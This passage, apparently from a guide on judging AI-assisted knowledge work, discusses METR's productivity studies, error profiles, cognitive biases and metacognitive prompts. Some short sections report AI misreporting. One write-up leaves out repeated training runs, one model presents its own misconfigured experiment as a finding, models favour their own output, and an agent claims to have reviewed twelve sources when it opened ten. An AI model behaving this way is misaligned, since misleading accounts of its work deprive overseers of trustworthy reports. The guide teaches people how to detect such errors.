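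The trial's measurement of how AI affects programmers' work is now out of date. It tested tools from the first half of 2025, and today's agents complete far longer tasks. Becker and colleagues also warned against generalising, because their developers worked on large, old projects they knew very well, which left the AI less to add. People's poor judgement of the time AI saves them is a separate problem, which better tools may not fix.

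### Why the follow-up could not settle the question

METR started a second experiment in August 2025 with newer tools, collecting data on more than 800 tasks from 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial. METR (2026) reported in February that the results were unreliable. In the raw data, AI cut the returning developers' time by 18% (interval from a 38% cut to a 9% increase) and the new recruits' time by 4% (interval from a 15% cut to a 9% increase), so both intervals include the possibility of no effect.

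The larger problem was that developers no longer wanted to work without AI. More of them declined to take part because they would have to do half their tasks without it. Of those who joined, 30% to 50% said they held back some tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One wrote of avoiding tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it. Another completed none of the tasks for which AI was not allowed. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people more selective.

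People also had trouble keeping track of time. A developer who sets an agent to work and turns to something else can't easily say how long the first task took. The analyst has the same difficulty if the agent extracts figures during a meeting, because preparing the briefing took three hours in total but perhaps only one hour of the analyst's own time.

METR thinks that AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year before, and that the raw estimates are probably too low. The second conclusion assumes that developers held back the tasks on which AI really helps most. If they couldn't tell where AI helps, leaving out the tasks they chose would have little effect on the average. METR's interpretation therefore depends on developers' impressions, which the experiment was meant to avoid relying on.

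With its experiment having problems, METR also surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers, academics and managers, between February and April 2026. It published the results in May. The median respondent said that AI made them three times as fast. The median estimates of how much more valuable their work had become were lower, at 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording of the question.

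Gains in speed and value differ because AI changes what people choose to do. A researcher may use it to build an interactive display of their data in an hour instead of days, but the display adds little value if the project hardly needed it. The analyst's 90-figure draft has the same flaw.

METR gives several reasons to doubt the size of the reported gains. People gave different answers to two questions that should have produced roughly equal ones. METR's own staff, who know the results of the 2025 trial best, reported the smallest gains of any group, although METR concedes that they may have overcorrected or do different work. It also examined seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. Public output was available for two of them, and METR was confident that both had overstated their gains. About 2% of the people it emailed responded, and enthusiasts may well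 have been more likely to respond.

### Felt gains elsewhere

Other studies of programmers show a similar gap, but its cause is less certain. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, found that users and vendors reported the largest gains, while independent measurements showed the smallest. The extremes are about 70 percentage points apart. Anthropic's employees estimated that AI had raised their productivity by 50%, while METR found a 19% slowdown. The review attributes this difference to the method of measurement alone, since both studies involved AI models from 2025. That conclusion is too strong, because the people and projects also differed, and Anthropic counted 67% more merged pull requests per engineer per day, a measure that doesn't rely on employees' estimates.

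In *Equal Access, Unequal Gains?* (2026), Stray and colleagues compared how productive developers felt with two years of records from 703 code repositories at NAV IT, a public-sector organisation in Norway. Developers felt more productive after AI tools arrived, but activity such as the number of changes saved per week did not rise significantly. The developers may still have been right, because a count of changes wouldn't reflect better code, or the same code written with less frustration.

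Developers' impressions and activity logs can agree without confirming that AI made the developers more productive. In *Evolving with AI* (2026), 82.3% of surveyed developers said that AI tools had increased their productivity, and logs showed that the number of characters AI users typed grew by 587 each month, compared with 75 for non-users. But typing is an odd measure of productivity when the tool itself writes code. A log can correct an impression only if it measures what the work is meant to achieve, which these logs don't fully do.

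### Can an impression serve as the record of progress?

The case against relying on impressions runs as follows:

1. A record of progress must rise when performance rises and fall when it falls.
2. A worker's impression of a task comes largely from what is easy to notice: how smooth the output is, how hard the work felt, how sure the AI sounded.
3. AI can change all of these without making the work more accurate or faster.
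4. In ordinary work, people seldom learn the truth in time to correct the impression.
5. An impression can therefore drift away from performance unnoticed, so it cannot serve as the record.

The first premise is close to a definition. Experiments support the next two, at least for confidence in answers. Koch describes experiments by Steyvers and colleagues with 301 participants, in which longer AI explanations made people more confident in the AI's answers without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones. In another experiment, by Li and colleagues, people's confidence in their own judgements followed the confidence the AI expressed, and stayed higher after the AI was gone. There is less evidence on felt effort.

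The fourth premise holds better for some kinds of work than for others. A programmer whose code crashes finds out within seconds, but the analyst may never hear about a wrong trade figure. Nobody who does a task with AI learns how long it would have taken without it. In Li's experiment, even immediate feedback reduced the effect of the AI's confidence but didn't remove it.

If an analyst always overrated briefings by the same amount, their impressions could still show improvement from one month to the next, just as a bathroom scale that reads two pounds heavy still shows weight loss. But there is little reason to expect the error to stay constant. A new model may write more smoothly, sound surer and take less effort to use, so the analyst's impression would improve even if accuracy did not. Memory adds another error. In 2026, METR's respondents estimated that the value of their work had been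 1.3 times what it would have been without AI in March 2025, and 2 times a year later. The increase may be real, or respondents may have remembered the earlier gain as smaller than it was.

The strongest evidence against discarding people's impressions comes from the same METR data. In the 2025 trial, the correlation between how long developers expected a task to take and how long it took was 0.64 with AI and 0.59 without it. Becker and colleagues conclude that the developers judged the relative length of tasks well but got the direction of AI's effect wrong. This pattern resembles good discrimination combined with a large bias.

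Developers may even have some sense of where AI helps. A reanalysis of the follow-up's public data estimated that AI saved 12% of the time on tasks that developers had expected it to shorten by at least an hour, and 5% on the rest. This is weak support, because the author tried several ways of dividing the tasks before choosing one that brought out the difference, and gave no margins of error. The data also had all the selection problems that METR described. Still, the result makes METR's guess about the withheld tasks a little more credible.

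An analyst's impressions are a reasonable guide to which briefing will take longest, which sources to check first, and perhaps where to try the agent next, but a poor guide to how much the agent helped or whether the analyst is improving. People can also undervalue AI help. Koch cites an experiment by He, Kuiper and Gadiraju in which people who overestimated their own competence relied on AI advice too little. A tool that makes people stop and plan may also improve their work while feeling less helpful.

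An analyst can test an impression by writing it down before they know the answer. Before starting a briefing, they note how long they expect it to take, and before tracing ten of its figures, they note how confident they are in each. Afterwards they fill in the results. Five briefings give 50 figures, enough to reveal a 20-point bias in the analyst's confidence. A forecast of how long the briefing would take without the agent can be tested only if the analyst sometimes does a comparable one by hand.

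### Questionnaires about metacognition

Asking people about their metacognition is a quicker way to assess it. Sidra and Mason, who proposed the four steps for working with AI, also produced a self-report scale for AI users. On such scales, people rate how well statements about their habits describe them. A statement might read "I check the AI's output against my goal."

A high rating on that statement shows that the person believes they check, but not that the checks catch anything or that the person is more confident in right answers than in wrong ones. To measure calibration, the person has to give answers that somebody can mark and state their confidence before the marking. Self-ratings and measured calibration can easily give different results for the same person, as the overconfidence of people who describe themselves as AI-literate suggests.

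Research on education suggests that scales on which AI users rate their own metacognition may predict little about their performance. *Performance-based metacognitive tests versus self-report* cites a 2012 finding that self-reported metacognition correlated at only 0.18 with academic performance (confidence interval 0.10 to 0.26). Squaring the correlation shows that self-reports accounted for about 3% of the variance in performance. Tests that require people to demonstrate metacognition seem to predict better, but the paper reports only two known standardised ones with evidence of validity and reliability. These results come from students, and a scale written for AI users could do better or worse.

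Questionnaires cover things that calibration measures such as the Brier score don't, including whether someone planned the work and what they did about their doubts. An analyst could give every wrong figure in a briefing a 40% chance of being right and every right one 90%, then send the briefing without correcting the errors.

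## Anticipating the AI's errors and one's own biases

Before the agent starts, the analyst can ask how it usually goes wrong on this kind of task, rather than waiting to question the finished figures. The answer is an error profile, a list of the kinds of error a given AI system makes on a given kind of task and how often it makes each.

An accuracy rate contains much less information than a description of where an agent makes errors. Suppose two agents each extract 36 of 40 figures correctly, so both are 90% accurate. The first agent's four errors all come from trade tables, where it takes last year's column, while the second agent's could be anywhere. If ten of the figures come from trade tables, the analyst can find all of the first agent's errors by tracing those ten, which takes 20 minutes. To find all of the second agent's errors, the analyst has to trace all 40 figures, which takes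 80 minutes.

Overall scores for AI models hide similar differences. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* compares models on an index that the research group Epoch AI compiles from many tests. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scores 166 overall and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scores 164, but on software engineering alone Astra scores 164 and Fable 167. The gaps are small, but a programmer choosing by overall score would still pick the wrong model.

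### Sorting errors by the check that finds them

For planning purposes, the most useful way to sort an AI's errors is by how someone would detect them.

| Error | Example in the briefing | Check that finds it | Check that misses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented fact | A figure credited to a report that doesn't contain it | Opening the source | Reading the draft |
| Omission | No mention of a revision announced in one source | Comparing the draft with a list made from the sources | Tracing the figures in the draft |
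| Misread objective | Working links that lead only to front pages | Using the result as its reader would | A test the agent wrote itself |
| Faulty reasoning | A rise in export prices described as a rise in export volume | Redoing the step | Tracing the figures, which are all correct |
| Work wrongly reported as complete | "All twelve sources reviewed" when the agent opened ten | Reading the activity log | Reading the agent's report |

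So far the analyst has mainly checked the work by tracing figures, which reliably finds only the first kind of error. Omissions are especially easy to miss because nothing on the page looks doubtful.

Some failures combine several kinds of error. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of computing time to invent a better way of training AI models. Neither came close to the human-made method used for comparison. Both repeated near-identical training runs, which made it more likely that a useless method would look good by chance. Fable's write-up mentioned the repeats in passing and Sol's left them out. Owen and Bye say the write-ups weren't directly untrue, so a reader could have checked every sentence and found nothing wrong, but the repeats were visible in the records of the runs.

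More capable models still misread objectives. Mowshowitz (2026) complains in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted. This is a commentator's judgement, not a measurement, but it's another reason to have the agent complete one figure before it does the other 39.

### How often models guess

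Models differ widely in how often they invent an answer. The testing firm Artificial Analysis asks them factual questions on many topics. Its "hallucination rate" measures how often a model guesses instead of declining to answer, counting only the questions it fails to answer correctly. In October, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) put the rate at 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol.

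The rate is the share of wrong guesses among the questions a model did not answer correctly, so a rate of 50% does not mean that half of its answers are wrong. Out of every 100 questions, Carbon answered 58 correctly, guessed wrongly on about five (11% of the other 42) and declined to answer about 37. So about 7% of the answers it gave were wrong.

Judging by the published scores, Claude Opus 5.5 answered about 65 questions correctly, got 17 wrong and declined 17, so about 21% of the answers it gave were wrong. This assumes that the overall score is right answers minus wrong ones, which fits the figures for both Gemini models. Opus therefore got more questions right than Carbon but gave more than three times as many wrong answers. An analyst would probably prefer Carbon's results, because a missing figure is easier to notice than an invented one.

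These were general knowledge questions, whereas an agent with twelve documents open can look up its figures. It should make things up much less often, and the models might rank differently too. The analyst can still use the test to see which models need watching when a source doesn't contain the required figure.

### Errors of judgement on real work

Some poor drafts contain no false statements. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) describes a November test in which Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand against the standard it expects of employees. No model met that standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two score roughly the same on Epoch's general index.

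In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. The last weakness matters most for the briefing, because one of its criteria is that a reader can find the week's main change in the first paragraph. A draft can get all 40 figures right and still open with the wrong one. The models also preferred their own output to better human work, so the analyst shouldn't ask the agent which of two openings is stronger if it wrote one of them.

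An earlier round, which covered six models and eleven tasks (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*), included a good example of faulty reasoning. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other AI models but set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. GPT-6 Astra then presented those failures as a key finding about the models. The 22% figure matched the data, so to find the error, a reviewer had to ask why so many runs came back empty.

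These tests cover few tasks at one organisation with high standards. Epoch also dropped a simple chart-making task because Claude Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably in one try, so the averages leave out some work that AI already does well. The models generally did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on work that needed judgement. The analyst can probably expect AI to be better at extracting figures than at deciding which ones matter.

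### Biases that let errors through

An AI's error reaches the reader only if the analyst misses it, so a profile of the AI covers only part of the problem. Sidra and Mason list several mental shortcuts that distort how people use AI.

Anchoring means giving too much weight to the first information one receives. If the agent's draft opens with a fall in gas prices, the analyst may improve that paragraph without asking whether the trade revision should come first.

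Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. An analyst who thinks a port strike cut exports might tell the agent to find evidence that it did. The agent will probably find some, even if most sources attribute the fall to weak demand. It is safer to ask what explains the fall in exports.

The halo effect leads people to infer one strength from another. For example, an analyst who finds a report's energy section flawless may skim its trade section. People may be especially prone to this with AI. In experiments reported in *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023), participants answered questions alongside a human or an AI partner and repeatedly judged the partner's performance. They expected the AI to do better than a person on average and to vary less across types of problem, but an AI with uneven skills does vary across them.

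The sunk-cost fallacy is continuing with something because of what one has already spent on it. For example, an analyst who has spent 90 minutes rewriting the instruction for two awkward sources tries once more, although reading both without the AI would take half an hour. The 90 minutes can't be recovered, so the analyst should compare only how much more time each option would take.

Automation bias means accepting an output because a machine produced it. For example, an agent's table shows exports at ten times last week's level, and someone puts the figure in the briefing because it is in the table. *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration* (Ahmed, Anni and Rony, 2026), a review of research on how such collaboration fails, attributes this bias to output that looks fluent, confident and objective. Asking the AI to explain itself may not help. In the user studies in *Does the Whole Exceed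 its Parts?* (2020), explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation, whether or not it was correct.

Algorithm aversion is the opposite mistake. Ahmed and colleagues describe people rejecting an accurate system after seeing it fail once. For example, an analyst who catches the agent inventing a source in March might extract every figure by hand until June. The invented source is a good reason to open every source the agent cites, but it is weak evidence of how well the agent copies numbers from a table. Both mistakes come from trusting a system equally on every task when it deserves more trust on some than on others.

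### Learning where an AI fails

*Beyond Accuracy* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) examines how people learn an AI's error boundary, the line between the cases it gets right and those it gets wrong. Participants watched objects come off a simulated production line and repeatedly decided whether to accept an AI's judgement that an object was defective. The AI's errors depended on visible features such as shape and colour, and participants could learn from the result of each decision.

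People did better when a simple rule described the AI's errors, when the AI failed every time the rule applied instead of only sometimes, and when the objects had fewer features to keep track of. People can learn a rule like "It takes last year's column in trade tables", but "It sometimes misreads long tables, mostly when the units change" is much harder to learn.

*Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?* (2020) argues that predictable performance may be worth a slight loss of accuracy. If the first of the two agents above got 35 figures right instead of 36, and all five errors were still in the trade tables, the analyst would be wise to keep it.

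The production line was unusually helpful because people saw the correct answer straight away. Ahmed and colleagues conclude that people need meaningful feedback on performance to tell an AI's strengths from its weaknesses, but ordinary work often provides none. That may be why the developers in METR's 2025 trial kept overestimating how much the AI helped.

Error boundaries may also be getting harder to learn. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, finds that the newest model's remaining weak spots are no longer simple errors or invented facts, which makes them harder to describe. If he is right, the remaining errors are the kind Bansal's participants had the most trouble with.

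The analyst can create feedback by logging each error with the date, model version, error type and source. Suppose tracing all 40 figures turns up four errors, three of them among the ten trade figures. If errors were random, three or more of the four would be in the trade figures only about 4% of the time. This suggests a pattern, but the analyst would have found a cluster in the oldest sources or the longest tables just as striking, and when several patterns are possible, one will often appear by chance. Finding the same cluster in a second briefing would be much better evidence.

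### Committing to an answer first

People can protect themselves against anchoring by writing down their own answer before they see the AI's. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested this with 199 people who chose ingredient swaps for meals with an AI's help. Some saw the AI's suggestion and an explanation straight away. Others used designs that made them think first, one of which required them to choose before the suggestion appeared. People using those designs followed wrong suggestions less often. But they gave the worst ratings to the designs that helped most, so the analyst may well dislike the habit even if it works. The main comparison grouped three designs, so the benefit of answering first alone could be larger or smaller than the group's result.

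Committing to an answer before seeing the AI's has a drawback. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) asked 19 veterinary radiologists to read X-rays with an AI's help. Those who recorded a provisional reading first agreed with the AI less often, whether or not it was right. They were also less likely to seek a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with it. They may have anchored on their own answers.

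Writing down an answer before reading the AI's makes people more independent of it, but this helps only when they know the subject well enough to judge it themselves. The analyst knows energy statistics well, and could skim the energy sources for ten minutes and write down the week's main change before opening the AI's draft. A guess about trade, which the analyst knows poorly, would add little. When the analyst's answer differs from the AI's, it's best to go back to the source rather than simply pick one.

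### The premortem

A premortem is an exercise in which people imagine, before starting, that a plan has already failed, and then explain why. The psychologist Gary Klein popularised it in 2007 as a method for teams. One person can do it in about ten minutes:

1. Write the plan in a few lines, including the instruction to the agent and the planned checks.
2. State the failure as a fact: "The briefing went out on Friday with a serious error, and a reader found it."
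3. Spend five minutes writing down how it happened, as specific events. In a team, everyone writes alone before anyone speaks, so that the first speaker doesn't anchor the rest.
4. Match each event to the check that would have caught it. In a team, people first read out one reason each in turn until they run out.
5. Change the plan where an event is likely or costly and no check covers it.

The analyst might write, "The agent couldn't open one report and used a news story about it instead." No planned check covers this, because the figure in the news story may match the one in the draft. The analyst adds a line to the instruction telling the agent to list every document it failed to open, and plans to compare the list with the log.

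Klein wrote that imagining an event has already happened improves people's ability to identify the correct reasons for future outcomes by 30%, and many guides to the method repeat the figure. He cited an experiment by Mitchell, Russo and Pennington (1989), *Back to the Future*, but it didn't test whether anyone had foreseen the actual cause of a failure. The researchers asked people to explain events and varied whether each event lay in the past or the future, and whether it was certain or only possible. Setting the event in the past made little difference to the explanations. Treating it as certain led people to write longer explanations with a higher proportion of specific incidents.

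Their result does support the wording of the second step, since "The briefing contained an error" should produce more concrete reasons than "What might go wrong?" Whether the reasons are any better is unknown. Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010) later found that a premortem lowered people's confidence in a plan more than listing its pros and cons did. That is useful if they were overconfident, but it isn't evidence that a premortem helps people foresee problems. Since the exercise takes ten minutes, weak evidence may be enough to justify it.

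### Where to spend checking time

A premortem can easily produce more worries than the analyst has time to check. The analyst can rank them by expected loss, the chance of an error multiplied by the harm it would do if missed.

Suppose the draft has a 5% chance of citing an invented source. If a reader repeats the claim in public, the analyst's team will have to contact everyone who received the briefing, send a correction and recheck earlier issues, which takes 40 hours. The draft also has a 30% chance of containing a formatting slip that takes half an hour to fix. A 20-minute check for either error would catch 80% of cases.

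| Error | Chance | Cost if missed | Expected loss | Loss the check prevents | Result after 20 minutes of checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented source | 5% | 40 hours | 2 hours | 96 minutes | 76 minutes gained |
| Formatting slip | 30% | 30 minutes | 9 minutes (0.15 hours) | 7 minutes | 13 minutes lost |

The check is worth doing only for the invented source, even though the formatting slip is six times as likely. But a script that finds formatting slips in one minute would be worth running.

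The 5% is only a rough estimate. If one of the last 20 briefings contained an invented source, that would suggest a rate of 5%, but the true rate could be anywhere from well under 1% to about 25%. The decision doesn't need a precise figure. A 20-minute check breaks even when it prevents 20 minutes of expected loss, which happens when the chance of an invented source is about 1%. For a formatting slip, the chance would have to be above 83% before the check was worthwhile.

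People may skip a worthwhile check because they pay for it and somebody else pays for the error. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, express this as a rule. A self-interested person who trusts the AI's stated odds will accept its answer when

AI's chance of being right ≥ own chance of being right − effort ÷ stakes

where the stakes are the difference to that person between a right and a wrong answer. Suppose the agent is right about a figure 90% of the time, and the analyst is right 98% of the time after two minutes of tracing. If a wrong figure costs an hour, effort divided by stakes is 2 ÷ 60, or about 3 percentage points. The agent would need to be right 95% of the time, so the analyst traces the figure. But if colleagues bear most of that hour and the analyst loses only ten minutes, the allowance grows to 20 points and the threshold falls to 78%. Accepting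 the figure is now the rational choice for the analyst and a bad one for the team, without any automation bias.

Holstein and colleagues then tested whether changing the stakes changes behaviour. They paid 180 people to sort 30 distorted photographs into categories by accepting an AI's answer or working out their own. One group earned 6 pence for every correct answer. Another earned 3 pence for every correct answer, plus a 6-pence bonus for answering correctly without the AI on photographs where the AI's confidence was low. The second group relied less on the AI's wrong answers, and people and AI together did better. A third group could earn a 3-pence bonus on any photograph, and some of them pursued the bonus at the expense of accuracy. Sorting photographs is very different from writing briefings, but the result suggests that a manager should reward checks on the figures most likely to be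 wrong, rather than the total number of checks.

### When the profile is out of date or incomplete

An error profile describes one version of one system, and companies now replace their models every few months or even weeks. Between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, the rate of guessing rose from 50% to 59%, while the overall score improved by five points. Artificial Analysis also found that GPT-6.2 Sol scored 14 points lower than its predecessor on one test in its coding index because it was more likely to omit key facts. A user who had learned to trust the older model to give complete answers would have had no warning of the change.

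*A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019) argues that updating an AI that advises people on decisions can make the team worse even when it makes the AI better. A more accurate version may make new errors in cases where users have learned to rely on the AI, and in the three high-stakes fields the paper examined, standard training methods did nothing to prevent this. The kinds of error also change as models improve. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* describes a test built on long office projects, in which the weaker models failed at basic execution and stronger ones failed in other ways.

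The profile should carry a date for this reason, but it is still worth keeping. The analyst can keep two old briefings whose figures have all passed a trace, and run them again after each update. A script can compare the new figures with the checked ones in minutes, though a person still needs to read the draft for omissions and poor judgement. The five kinds of error and the checks that find them should also remain valid for longer than any model's error rates.

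A list of expected errors can also distract people from other errors. Drew, Võ and Wolfe (2013), in *The Invisible Gorilla Strikes Again*, asked 24 radiologists to search lung scans for nodules. The researchers had inserted a picture of a gorilla that was 48 times the size of an average nodule, and 20 of the 24 didn't report seeing it. An analyst who looks only for invented sources and last year's values could miss a chart printed upside down.

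For this reason, some of the checking time should go to figures chosen at random, whatever the profile predicts. A single sample of ten can easily miss an unexpected kind of error that affects one figure in ten, but the chance that four weekly samples all miss it is under 2%.

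## Questions that prompt workers to plan, monitor and evaluate

An error profile or a premortem helps only if the analyst thinks of it at the right moment, and people busy with a task often don't. A guiding prompt can remind them with a question such as "Which of these figures would do the most harm if it were wrong?"

The word "prompt" is confusing here because most people now use it for what they type to a chatbot, while education researchers were already using it for short questions and hints to learners. Breitwieser, Bittermann and colleagues (2026), in *Digital Prompting in Education*, found 283 different labels for such prompts in 1,238 publications, and most of the labels appeared in only one. They warn that the chatbot meaning has made the older research harder to find.

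A guiding prompt also differs from an instruction, a checklist item and feedback. An instruction goes to the AI, for example "List every document you couldn't open." A checklist item names an action that the analyst already knows is right, such as "Trace ten figures at random." Feedback is information about how something turned out, for example that three of those ten figures were wrong. A guiding prompt leaves the answer open, so it suits decisions that depend on this week's sources. When the right action is the same every week, a checklist item is quicker.

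### The CSIRO questions, made specific

Sidra and Mason, the CSIRO researchers who proposed the four steps, suggest two questions each for planning, monitoring and evaluation. Because these questions have to fit any task, workers can easily answer them, for example by saying yes to "Am I making progress?", without doing anything differently. The analyst needs questions whose different answers would lead to different actions.

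| Stage | CSIRO question, in substance | The analyst's version | What the answer can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | What am I trying to achieve? | What will readers decide with this briefing, and which figures does that depend on? | Which figures to include and which to trace first |
| Planning | What errors should I expect from this tool on this task? | What did the agent get wrong last time on these sources, and which check would catch it? | The instruction, or the list of checks |
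| Monitoring | Are we getting closer to the objective? | How many figures are still untraced, and how many minutes are left? | Whether to continue, cut figures or ask for more time |
| Monitoring | Which biases may be affecting my judgement? | Which figure have I accepted without opening its source, and why? | Which source to open next |
| Evaluation | Could I have used the AI better? | Which part took longer with the agent than it would have taken me by hand? | Who does that part next week |
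| Evaluation | What should I do differently next time? | Which line of the instruction or the plan will I change? | Next week's instruction or plan |

Suppose the first monitoring question shows that the analyst has 30 figures to trace and 45 minutes left. At two minutes each, the analyst can trace only 22, so the briefing has to drop eight figures or go out later. The analyst would not have worked this out from a general sense of making progress.

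The question about biases needed the most rewriting because people usually can't observe a bias in themselves. Someone who trusts a smooth draft too much will sincerely report being careful, but they can notice that they haven't opened a source. The fifth question is the weakest of the six because it relies on the analyst's estimate of how long the work would have taken by hand.

### Evidence from computer-based learning

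Most experiments on guiding prompts involve students learning from a computer. The broadest summary is Herbert Thomann and Viola Deutscher's meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of many others) in Thomann's *Personalized Learning in Vocational Education* (2025). It covers 68 experiments comparing learners who saw on-screen prompts with learners who didn't. Some prompts gave help with the subject, while others were metacognitive, such as "How can I best organize the structure of the learning contents?"

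Prompts of all kinds raised scores on a later test by an average of *d* = 0.39, and metacognitive prompts raised them by 0.37. However, studies with disappointing results seemed to be missing from the journals, and correcting for this reduced the overall effect to 0.22. With an effect of that size, a randomly chosen learner who had prompts would outscore one who didn't about 56% of the time.

Other summaries report similar uncorrected figures. *Using Metacognitive Prompts to Promote Self-Regulated Learning and Academic Performance* (Guo, 2021) found an effect of 0.45 on performance and 0.38 on how well learners managed their own studying. *The effectiveness of self-regulated learning scaffolds on academic performance* (Zheng), which covered a wider range of supports, pooled 29 articles with 2,648 students and found an effect of 0.44. These summaries probably include many of the same experiments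 and are missing the same others, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent.

Some experiments found no clear benefit. Juříková, at Masaryk University in the Czech Republic, tested 110 undergraduates and found that metacognitive prompting did not significantly predict how much they learned. An experiment of that size would usually fail to detect an effect of 0.2, so the result doesn't contradict an average effect of that size.

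A bigger problem for the analyst is that only four of the experiments Thomann analysed involved working adults. Their average effect was 0.07, which is indistinguishable from zero. Two studies found that prompts made older adults and workers learn less, perhaps because they weren't used to being prompted. Four experiments are too few to show that prompts fail at work, but they are the closest to the analyst's situation and give no reason to expect an effect of 0.39.

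The outcome also differs, since these experiments measured what people had learned, while the analyst wants a correct briefing. The mechanism probably carries over, though. Designers of prompts assume that learners already have useful strategies but don't always apply them unasked. An analyst who knows how to trace a figure but forgets to do it has the same problem, and a question on the screen could plausibly help. It won't help an analyst who doesn't know how to read a trade table.

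### Fixed questions or questions made for the task

A general prompt, such as "What are the main points?", can be used with any subject. A directed prompt refers to the material, such as one that asked learners why they were multiplying to find the number of acceptable outcomes. In Thomann's meta-analysis, directed prompts had an average effect of 0.47 and general prompts 0.29. Experiments that combined the two averaged 0.57, but there were only nine. When the analysis controlled for whether every learner in an experiment saw the same prompts, the gap between directed and general prompts shrank to about 0.10, which could be due to chance.

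An AI can now write directed questions on the spot, although not always well. *MetaCues* (Singh, Taneja and colleagues, 2026) describes a search tool that shows guiding prompts beside an AI's answers. The team tried having a language model write the prompts, but its output was too erratic to meet their standards. In the final version, people wrote all the prompts in advance, and the model only helped choose between versions. The tool encouraged users who had asked no follow-up questions to ask some, and praised those who already had. The team added the praise because people in pilot tests disliked reminders to do what they thought they were already doing.

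Newer models may write better questions, but none of these studies directly compared fixed questions with AI-written ones. The analyst can get most of the benefit of both by keeping a few fixed questions and filling in the details each week. For example, "What could go wrong with this source?" becomes "What could go wrong with the revised export table?" This takes seconds, and choosing the detail is part of planning.

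### Before, during and after the work

In Thomann's meta-analysis, prompts shown before learning started had an average effect of 0.33, and timed prompts during learning had an average effect of about 0.23. The first figure comes from only six experiments, so the difference means little. Only one experiment showed its prompts afterwards. *Designing for Self-Regulation*, a review of 19 studies, found that prompts to reflect were the most common and often worked, while researchers had neglected prompts to predict. Before starting, the analyst would ask which errors to expect, and this kind of question therefore has the least evidence behind it.

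What sets off a prompt may matter more than when it appears. Prompts that responded to a learner's action, such as giving a wrong answer or opening a page, averaged 0.45, compared with 0.24 for prompts on a timer. The figures come from different experiments, but the difference is plausible because a timer will interrupt people who don't need help and miss some who do.

Forshaw, in *The Metacognition Paradox*, recommends pausing when the direction of the work could still change, such as before committing to an approach or after a surprising result. She presents this as a design principle that still needs testing. Such points are fairly easy to find when working with an agent. The analyst could ask the planning questions before sending the instruction, and the monitoring questions when the table of figures arrives, when a trace fails, and after the first hour. A reminder every ten minutes would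 mostly interrupt the analyst's other work while the agent read.

The tool that Singh and colleagues built showed a new question every two and a half minutes, after waiting for a three-second pause in the person's activity. The team tested it with 146 people, who spent up to 25 minutes researching either whether to ban social media for under-16s or whether to allow music during school exams. Half the groups had the prompts, and the other half used the same tool without them.

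People with prompts searched more broadly on the music question (*d* = 0.40), but on the social media question the difference was small and could have been due to chance. Singh and colleagues suggest that prompts have more effect when people know less about a topic and have weaker opinions. That may be right, but one narrow success among the eight measures of search behaviour they tested is weak evidence.

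The prompts also made people more confident in their opinions about both topics. They clicked on an average of 2.8 sources, compared with about 2.5 without prompts, which isn't a reliable difference. They may have thought harder about what they read, but Singh and colleagues acknowledge that the study can't show whether the extra confidence was justified. An analyst could easily feel just as reassured after answering six good questions about a briefing that contains four wrong figures.

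### Microsoft's experiment with planning panels

The most relevant evidence comes from the experiment by Kewenig and colleagues at Microsoft Research, in which 297 adults in the United States each wrote two briefs. One advised a city on whether to adopt a four-day week for its staff, and the other advised a consulting firm's client on introducing hybrid work. Participants wrote in an editable document beside a chat with OpenAI's GPT-5.3. Half of each group started with the four-day week and half with hybrid work.

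For the first brief, 153 of them had a scaffold made of two panels. After they typed a request, the first panel showed editable fields for the goal, covering the message, the reader, what the reader should do or think afterwards, the main purpose, and how deep to go. The second panel broke up the task, with suggested ways to analyse the problem, a structure for the brief and difficulties to address. An AI generated these suggestions from the request and the person's earlier choices, and people could accept them, change them or ask for others before the AI wrote a draft. The other 144 had only the chat and the document, and nobody had panels for the second brief.

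| Measure | First brief: with panels / without | Second brief: had panels earlier / never had them |
|---|---|---|
| Quality, difference between the groups | *g* = 0.29 | *g* = 0.21 |
| Time spent | 27.8 / 16.4 minutes | 10.8 / 10.6 minutes |
| Recalled the topic three days later | 64.6% / 45.6% | 54.4% / 38.0% |
| Mental load, 1 to 10 | 4.71 / 3.96 | 4.08 / 3.93 |
| Helpfulness of the AI, 1 to 5 | 0.34 lower with panels | Not asked |

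The effects on quality are small. A randomly chosen brief from the panel group would outscore one from the other group about 58% of the time on the first task and 56% on the second. The gaps were less than a tenth of a point on the 1-to-4 scoring scale.

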